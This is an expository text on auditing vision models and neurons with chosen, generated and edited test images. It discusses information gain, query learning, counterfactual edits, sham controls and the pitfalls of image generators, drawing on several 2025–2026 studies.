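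When there are many rival descriptions, one well-chosen image can eliminate several. Suppose a model accepts scenes that fit "a magenta triangle is to the left of a magenta pentagon", and the auditor assumes that it requires a triangle and a pentagon. Each of three further requirements may or may not apply: the triangle is magenta, the pentagon is magenta, and the triangle is on the left. That makes eight possible rules, which the auditor considers equally likely.

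If a share p of the rules accepts an image, the model's answer will reduce the auditor's uncertainty by an average of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and choosing among eight equally likely rules takes three. The table gives the values for four scenes, each of which contains one triangle, one pentagon and some irrelevant shapes.

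| Change from a scene that fits the full caption | Rules that accept and reject it | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 and 0 | 0 bits |
| green pentagon | 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| green pentagon and green triangle | 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits |
| green pentagon, green triangle, reversed order | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |

A yes to the last scene would leave only one rule, but that happens only one time in eight, and a no leaves seven. Changing one attribute at a time is better here because it takes three images. A scene with a green pentagon halves the list, one with a green triangle halves what is left, and one with the order reversed leaves a single rule. Testing rules one by one would take 4.4 images on average and up to seven.

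Klayman and Ha describe the same strategy in experiments where people had to find which feature of a letter earned a reward. The letter was an X or a T, large or small, black or white, and on the left or right, so there were eight possible one-feature rules. If a small black X on the left is correct, that eliminates four of them. People seldom used the strategy systematically because planning the tests and remembering the eliminated rules takes much effort, but a short program can do both.

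When some rules are more likely than others, p should be the total probability of the rules that accept the image. Suppose the description has a probability of 70% and seven rivals share the remaining 30% equally. An image on which the description disagrees with all seven yields 0.88 bits, while one on which it disagrees with only four yields 0.66. In this case, the auditor should look for an image on which the description disagrees with as many rivals as possible.

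The model's errors make each answer less informative. L3 mislabelled 22% of pictures even when it had the true caption. If such errors are random, an image that splits the rules evenly yields only about 0.24 bits, and a single unexpected answer shouldn't rule out any of them. The auditor can render the same combination of attributes several times with different positions and distractors. The majority answer over nine pictures would be wrong only about 3% of the time if the errors are independent.

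### What a model can and cannot be asked

Computer scientists have studied how much a learner gains from choosing its own questions. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) distinguishes several kinds of query about an unknown set. In a membership query, the learner presents one item and finds out whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set and finds out whether it is correct, receiving a counterexample if it isn't.

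Angluin illustrates equivalence queries with pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. Suppose a learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". One counterexample is a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the proposal although the first hand loses. Another is a hand with no pair whose highest card is a queen, against one whose highest card is a jack. Here the first hand wins but doesn't fit the proposal. These counterexamples correspond to the two errors in the table for images, and Angluin defines a separate query for each error. A subset query checks whether everything in the proposed set belongs to the unknown set, and a superset query checks whether the proposed set leaves out anything in the unknown set.

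An auditor with an image generator and access to a model can make membership queries by having the model label images. Nobody can answer an equivalence query, which asks whether a description matches the model's concept exactly, without checking every possible image or proving something about the network. Wason answered both kinds of query for his students. He told them whether each set of numbers fitted his rule and whether each rule they announced was right, but he gave no counterexamples to wrong rules. He remarks that in real life "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences".

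Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query is a random sample. Let ε be the rate of disagreement that the auditor will tolerate and δ the acceptable risk of ending up with a description that exceeds it. To test the i-th description, the auditor draws

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

fresh images. If the model and the description match on all of them, the auditor accepts the description. Otherwise the mismatch serves as a counterexample, and the auditor revises the description and draws a new sample. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 369 images for the first description, 439 for the second and 647 for the fifth. The growing samples pay for the extra chances to pass by luck, so the 5% risk covers the whole series of revisions. Like any such bound, it holds only for the source of the images.

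If some image always split the remaining rules evenly, 12 membership queries would single out one rule among the 2,643 captions in L3's dataset. But such images don't always exist. Angluin considers a case in which each of N candidate sets contains a single, different item. A membership query may then eliminate only one candidate, so the learner may need N − 1 queries. The same happens with grue-like rules that each depart from the description on a different image. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys several measures of how many queries a class of concepts requires.

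### Making the photographs

Angluin foresaw that a learning system might need an expert to classify an X-ray with a particular combination of features, which would have been hard for the system to produce in 1988. Programs such as the CLEVR renderer avoid this problem for simple scenes by drawing whatever objects the auditor specifies. For photographs, there are now three main methods.

The most direct way is to describe the combination in words and give that description to a text-to-image model. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* to test descriptions of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They work with a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network that predicts the neuron's response to any image. A language model reads captions of the 15 images, out of 1.2 million, that most excite the twin, and describes what the images share. It then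 turns the description into several prompts, an image generator renders them, and the researchers measure the twin's response to the results. For many neurons, they also test a second description, of the images that suppress the response.

Words don't specify precisely where a feature should appear or at what size or angle, so Lad and colleagues also rotate, scale and shift each generated image to find the version with the most extreme response. Because that search could produce strong responses by itself, they also apply it to random images as a control, and far fewer of those reach the same extremes.

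This test uses images that fit the description, so it can't show that the description is too narrow. The neuron might respond just as strongly to something the description omits. The second description helps as "MED" helped people in the modified version of Wason's task, but only with images that suppress the neuron. The scoring is also lenient for an audit, because it counts the best generated image for each neuron. To refute a description, an auditor would look for the image that fits it but gets the weakest response.

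Another method is to edit one attribute of a real photograph and compare the model's answers before and after. If a model accepts a picture of a bird on a branch, the auditor can remove the branch and leave the bird. Most of the background and lighting stays the same, so a changed answer suggests that the branch mattered, provided the edit altered nothing else. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference, and Wason mentions it as the strategy his students needed. A picture made from a prompt is less suited to this comparison because it differs from earlier pictures in many ways at once.

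Both methods require the auditor to think of the attribute first, whereas the third uses the model's own outputs to find it. Bender and colleagues start from a real image and let a generative model alter it, guided by the classifier, until the classifier's answer changes. A person then compares the two pictures and judges whether the feature that should determine the answer has changed. When they asked for a version of a blond woman that the classifier would no longer classify as blond, the result was sometimes a blond man. The description "blond hair" still applied but the classifier answered no, so the picture was a counterexample. It also suggested that the classifier might be using the person's sex.

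Such a search needs constraints because the quickest way to change a classifier's answer is often to alter many pixels by amounts too small to see, which reveals little about any feature a person could name. Some methods filter each change through a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic images, so that only natural-looking changes remain. Others penalise large changes, or produce several different altered versions in case the classifier relies on more than one unintended feature. Many of these methods need the classifier's internal gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output. An auditor who can only submit images has to generate many variants instead and keep those that change the answer.

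### What an unrefuted description has earned

Suppose a model passes all three tests of the magenta caption, rejecting the green pentagon, the green triangle and the reversed order. This eliminates seven of the eight rules, provided the pictures were correct and the answers weren't slips. But a model that requires the full caption only in scenes with fewer than six objects would have given the same three answers. So would one that also requires the two shapes to be the same size, if they were the same size in every picture. Neither rule was on the list, and the auditor has no evidence against either.

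How much a description is supported by passing a test therefore depends on its rivals. Passing on 50 images gives it almost no support if every plausible rival also gets them right, but a single image can support it strongly if most plausible rivals would have given the other answer. A description can also look strong because the auditor thought of too few rivals. A search guided by the model's outputs helps because it can turn up a feature nobody listed, though it can find only changes the generator can make.

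Constructed images aren't a random sample, so they don't give a bound such as 3/n on the disagreement rate. An auditor who has time to test a random sample as well should report its result with the list of rivals and the image that eliminated each one. A reader who thinks of another rival can then make an image to test it.

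## What tests with generated images have found, and how they mislead

Several research groups have automated making and testing such images. Most test descriptions of single neurons rather than of a whole model's concept. A neuron in a vision network combines numbers from earlier neurons into one number, its activation, which is high for some images and low for others. Calling it a "curly fur" neuron means claiming that its activation is high when an image shows curly fur and low otherwise. If high activation is treated as a yes, such a description can be too broad or too narrow in the same way as a description of a classifier.

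*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes MAIA (2024) as one of the first agents to run these tests. MAIA gives a language model tools for choosing, generating and editing images, and lets it design its own experiments on a neuron. Newer systems mostly fix the steps in advance, which makes their results easier to check.

### Drawing what the description says

The simplest test turns the description into pictures and measures whether they excite the neuron. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, start with the 20 photographs that excite a neuron most, crop each to the part that matters, sort the crops into groups and find words that match each group. They then give the words to an image generator and compute

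activation rate = generated images above the threshold / all generated images

The threshold is the activation that only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed. For one neuron, the photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron exceeded the threshold for 26% of the pictures of beards and 98% of the pictures of curly coats, so Ji and colleagues treat the beards as a probable mistake.

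Like the test Lad and colleagues ran on monkey neurons, this test uses only pictures meant to fit the description, so it can show that a description is too broad but not that it is too narrow. A neuron that responds to anything curly, including woollen jumpers, will still respond to almost every picture of a curly coat.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. Part of that lead comes from discarding descriptions that score below average, which automatically raises the average. Without this step, the rate was 72.9%. The system also skips neurons that have no clear preference, which are probably the hardest to describe.

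### Searching for a better description

LINE, the system of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated pictures to improve the description as well as to score it. It begins with ten category names, five that suit the neuron and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, and a generator draws five pictures of it. The concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts. The candidate with the highest score, including the summary, becomes the description.

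For one neuron, the best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and was selected. But the scores suggest that "weightlifting" is too narrow, since pool tables excite the neuron more than dumbbells do. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search follows the best path and misses other things a neuron may respond to.

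Their overall results show the same weakness. The search finds pictures that excite the neuron more, but its descriptions are barely better at predicting the neuron's response to a set of ordinary photographs. The probability that a generated picture of the concept excites the neuron more than a picture from a reference set was 0.90 for the best starting name and 0.95 after the search. The correlation between the description's predictions and the neuron's activation across those photographs rose only from 0.045 to 0.047, where 1 would be perfect. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their scoring rule, which rewards only high activation.

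A separate test works in the opposite direction, using an image editor to remove the named object from a real photograph so that the description no longer applies. If the neuron stays active, the description is too narrow or wrong. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the corresponding neurons close to zero, but these are selected examples, and Zaigrajew and colleagues give no overall rate.

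Even if the neuron's activation falls to zero when the volcano is removed, several explanations remain possible. The edit also removes a cone-shaped mountain and a plume of smoke, and the neuron might respond to either. Replacing the volcano with an ordinary conical mountain would be a better test.

### The same test on brains

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to find the part of the brain that represents a concept such as surfing. They usually look for places that respond strongly to pictures of surfing, but those pictures also show water and people in athletic poses.

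*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduces BrainTRACE, a system for separating a concept from the things that usually appear with it. It uses fMRI, a scan that measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. For each of 260 concepts, a language model names ten related things that don't require the concept. For surfing, these include a beach and a man fishing. An image generator then makes pictures of them, and an image editor removes or replaces the concept in pictures that show it. A model trained on scans of people looking at photographs predicts the brain's response to every picture, because scanning people for all of them would take too long.

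A group of voxels passes only if it responds more strongly to the concept than to the alternatives. When the researchers chose voxels by an earlier method based on activation alone, 73.4% of the concepts failed this test for the first person studied. When they chose voxels by how specific the response was, 23% failed, 38.7% passed, and the system gave no verdict on the rest.

These percentages appear to be shares of all 260 concepts. If so, about 37% of the concepts that BrainTRACE reported still failed on new pictures, which is much lower than 73.4% but still substantial.

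The standard is also strict. For the related concepts, the score compares a region's average response to the concept with its response to the ten alternatives that excite it most. A region that responds more to surfing on average can fail because a few beach scenes excite it strongly. The 73.4% is therefore not the share of regions that are unrelated to their concept.

Real scans, as well as predicted responses, support the result. In those scans, the average lead over related concepts, using the 50 best concepts for each method, was 0.71 for BrainTRACE's regions and 0.27 for the earlier method's. BrainTRACE also recovered known brain areas. For faces, 90% of its top 100 voxels lay in the established face areas.

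### Testing a whole model

An auditor who has a model's stated reason can edit the feature that the reason mentions. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this for 120 pairs of images and questions. The procedure has these steps:

1. Ask the model a question about a photograph, and then ask which visual feature led to its answer.
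2. Have a language model pick out that feature and write an instruction for changing it.
3. Have an image editor carry out the instruction, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green.
4. Ask the original question about the new image.
5. Have a language model judge whether the new answer makes sense given the change, and whether the new explanation reflects it.

An item scores 1 if it passes both parts of the last step and 0 otherwise. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

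The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the instructions and judged the results, but 0.56 when Qwen3-235B did both. That difference is as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 VL, a much smaller model.

One reason may be that the right verdict is often debatable. Suppose a model labels a man a doctor and gives his white coat and stethoscope as the reason, and the editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones. If the model still outputs "doctor", it may be relying on the coat. The stethoscope could have been part of its reason without being necessary for the answer, but Ding and colleagues count a reason as faithful only if changing it changes the output in a predictable way.

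This test concerns one answer about one photograph. A model could pass the test for a yellow light in that photograph and still use a different feature in a photograph of the next street.

Bender and colleagues test a classifier's behaviour more generally by altering a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A "teacher", which can be a person or a model trained on data without the shortcut, judges the altered pictures. The researchers then add each counterexample to the training data with its original label.

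One dataset contains 1,507 images of follicles, the structures in an ovary that hold egg cells. The classifier has to separate early follicles from growing ones, which have an extra layer of cells. Growing follicles are also usually larger, so a rule based only on size would classify 82% of these images correctly. It would misclassify only the large early follicles and the small growing ones.

Bender and colleagues therefore averaged accuracy over the four combinations of size and type, a measure on which the size rule scores 50%. Their original classifier scored 65.9%, and retraining on counterexamples raised this to 83.9%. In the examples they show, the alterations that changed the classifier's answer affected the follicle's size before retraining and its inner cells afterwards.

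A control experiment on a simpler dataset of grey squares used a teacher that accepted or rejected pictures at random. Retraining then reduced the classifier to guessing, so the gains from real teachers didn't come merely from having more pictures.

### What carries over from neurons to classifiers

The table shows what each test describes and which errors its images can reveal.

| Test | What it describes | Images | Errors it can reveal |
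|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | one neuron | pictures of the description | too broad |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, search | one neuron | pictures of many candidate concepts | both, for the concepts tried |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, removal | one neuron | photographs without the named object | too narrow |
| Golbari and colleagues | a group of voxels | pictures of the concept, related concepts and edited versions | both |
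| Ding and colleagues | a whole model's reason for one answer | photographs with the cited feature changed | an answer that doesn't depend on the reason |
| Bender and colleagues | a whole classifier's choice between classes | photographs altered until the answer changes | both, relative to the intended concept |

An auditor can use any of these kinds of image on a classifier by recording its answer instead of an activation. But results about a neuron don't transfer to the classifier, because the classifier's answer depends on many neurons at once, so a correct description of one neuron doesn't describe the classifier's concept. Ji and colleagues found a neuron that responded mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced accuracy mostly for cats and their relatives. That links the neuron to those answers, but a classifier could still recognise a cat by its ears when its eyes are closed.

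The 73.4% from BrainTRACE suggests that strong responses to pictures of a concept are weak evidence until someone has also tested pictures of the things that usually appear with it. The figure does not estimate how often a vision-language model's stated concept is wrong.

A neuron also has no natural cutoff for which images count as a match. Ji and colleagues set the cutoff at the top 1% of activations. At the top 5%, the same neuron might need a broader description. A classifier that outputs yes or no avoids this problem.

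### When the picture isn't what the auditor asked for

Image generators often fail to produce the unusual combinations that an auditor most needs. Ogata and colleagues generated 1,600 pictures for the Gavagai Benchmark, which includes combinations such as feathered camels, and only 69% passed a manual check.

If an auditor skips the check and the other 31% don't fit the description, a model that follows its description perfectly will reject 31% of the pictures that are supposed to fit it. The auditor will then wrongly conclude that the description is too broad.

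Image generators also often fail to leave things out. BrainTRACE's remaining failures often involved broad properties such as sky, reflections and contrasts of light. When Golbari and colleagues inspected the alternative images that drew the strongest responses for these concepts, many still contained the concept because the language and image models had failed to exclude it.

Abstract descriptions are also hard to test with generated images. One of LINE's candidates was "weighted axis", which gives an image generator little to draw. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for such concepts, the words they had added about lighting and camera angle often influenced the picture more than the concept did.

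As a control, a person can check every picture before seeing the model's answer. If 69% pass, the auditor has to generate and inspect about 145 pictures to obtain 100. The hardest combinations will also be scarce in the final set, because the pictures that pass are the ones the generator draws well.

A vision-language model can check the pictures more cheaply, as it does in BrainTRACE, but a person should still inspect a random sample of those it accepts. If a sample of 100 contains no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share of accepted pictures that are wrong is 3%. The checker also shouldn't be closely related to the model under test, because the two might make the same errors, such as mistaking feathers for wool.

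Ding and colleagues' procedure is vulnerable to this problem because the judge's prompt lists only texts, including the editing instruction but not the edited image. If the editor leaves the traffic light yellow and the model correctly reports a yellow light, the judge may mark the explanation as unfaithful.

### When an edit changes something else

An edit that makes the intended change can still mislead an auditor if it changes other things too. In LINE's removal test, the editor sometimes changed unrelated features or returned the picture at a different resolution, and the change in resolution alone could lower the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this when they increased the number of edited images.

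The editing instruction can be flawed before the editor applies it. Ding and colleagues tell their language model to change only one element, but one of the examples in their prompt turns a male firefighter into a woman and also replaces the hose with a cello. If the answer of the model being tested changed, nobody could tell which edit caused it.

A sham edit, one that disturbs the picture in the same way without touching the feature in question, shows how much of an effect comes from editing as such. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, provide a good example. They took the 100 photographs that most excited each neuron in the last layers of an image classifier called VGG19, and pasted a small square from another picture into a corner. The average activation was as follows:

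| Square pasted into the corner | Average activation |
|---|---|
| none | 2.98 |
| random | 2.68 |
| one from a picture that suppresses the neuron | 0.94 |

The suppressing square lowered the activation by 2.04, but a random square, used as a control, also lowered it by 0.30. About 15% of the suppressing square's effect might therefore have come from pasting in anything at all.

For the volcano, a sham edit could remove a tree or a building of similar size. Adding sham edits at least doubles the number of edits, and someone has to inspect them too. It is also hard to tell whether two edits are equally disruptive, because removing a volcano leaves a much larger gap to fill than removing a tree.

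Another check is to repeat the test with a second editor. When Ding and colleagues did this, keeping Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash changed only from 0.674 to 0.657. This suggests that the choice between those two editors matters little. It doesn't reveal mistakes in the instructions, because both editors followed instructions from the same language model.

### When the model responds differently to generated images

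A generated image can show exactly what the auditor asked for and still affect the network differently from a photograph. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) compared 793 photographs of scenes with generated counterparts. They made one set from text alone, naming the scene and the objects in each photograph, and another from both text and the photograph. They then measured the activation of 64 neurons in a network trained to recognise scenes.

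Of the 64 neurons, 42 were less active on the pictures generated from text, and 53 were less active on those generated from the photographs. If generated pictures made no difference, about 32 would have been less active on each set by chance.

The pictures made from text matched the originals only in their labels. A generated kitchen with the right list of objects may have smaller pans or a different layout, so some of the difference probably comes from content. The pictures made from photographs kept the layout but were sometimes visibly distorted. The researchers compressed and blurred the real photographs to test whether poor image quality explained the results. Medium compression and mild blurring didn't reproduce the full pattern, although strong blurring had more effect.

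One of their results is less impressive than it looks. In every pair where the counts differed, the generated picture strongly activated fewer neurons than the photograph did. This was guaranteed, because the comparison included only neurons that the photograph strongly activated.

A weaker response to generated pictures can make a good description look too broad to an auditor. Comparing generated pictures with each other reduces the problem if generation weakens the response to both by a similar amount. A more direct control is to repeat a few of the tests with real photographs, which is easy for a rusty iron block but impossible for a camel covered in feathers.

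A less demanding option is to use a second generator for the final test. LINE's scores on a benchmark of generated images fell somewhat when it searched with a different generator from the one the benchmark used, but the two versions did about equally well on the test with ordinary photographs. Part of a high score can therefore come from using the same generator to find a description and to judge it. Running more generators would add computing time, and generating images already takes up 88% of LINE's.

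### When nobody thinks of the right rival

A test can compare a description only with alternatives that a person or program has proposed. LINE failed to describe a feature related to graduation clothes because its ten starting names were unrelated to them, and the language model's later proposals never got close enough to lead to the right description. Golbari and colleagues note the same limit in BrainTRACE, whose regions may be specific only relative to the alternatives it tried.

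Rules that depend on something being absent are especially easy to miss. For example, a neuron can respond to a Border Collie's markings only when the picture doesn't also show features of a Leonberger, a large dog breed. This behavior can come from a positive connection to a detector for collie markings and a negative connection to a detector for Leonberger features.

The photographs that excite this neuron most show collies without Leonbergers, so a description based on them will mention only the collie. Pictures generated from that description will excite the neuron too. A removal test doesn't help, because there is no Leonberger in the picture to remove. Someone has to add one, as Hesse and colleagues did in effect with their suppressing squares.

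They also studied this kind of rule in a whole classifier. They trained it to separate benign from malignant skin lesions on pictures where every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction discouraged the classifier from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but the classifier still treated a missing patch as evidence that a lesion was malignant.

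| Pictures | Standard correction | Correction that also covers absence |
|---|---|---|
| benign, with patch | 96% | 91% |
| benign, without patch | 66% | 74% |
| malignant, without patch | 88% | 88% |
| malignant, with patch | 17% | 43% |

An auditor who tested the first classifier by removing patches from benign pictures would have seen its accuracy drop by 30 points, but adding patches to malignant pictures lowers it by 71. After the second correction, adding a patch to malignant pictures still lowers accuracy from 88% to 43%, so much of the shortcut remains. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this correction largely removed the bias, because average accuracy on pictures without patches matched that of a classifier trained on unbiased data.

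An auditor can look for such rules by collecting the images that a model rejects most confidently, listing what they contain, and adding those things one at a time to images the model accepts. Each real addition needs a sham one, and the list may be long. In the skin lesion experiment, covering absence as well as presence roughly doubled the computation, even with only two classes.

Bender and colleagues' search needs no such list, but a person still has to examine the pictures and recognise what changed. The outcome also depends on how the search generates the pictures. On the grey squares, where the classifier relied on the background, the best method raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, while two other methods left it at 51.1%. An auditor who had used one of those two might have concluded that the classifier used no shortcut.
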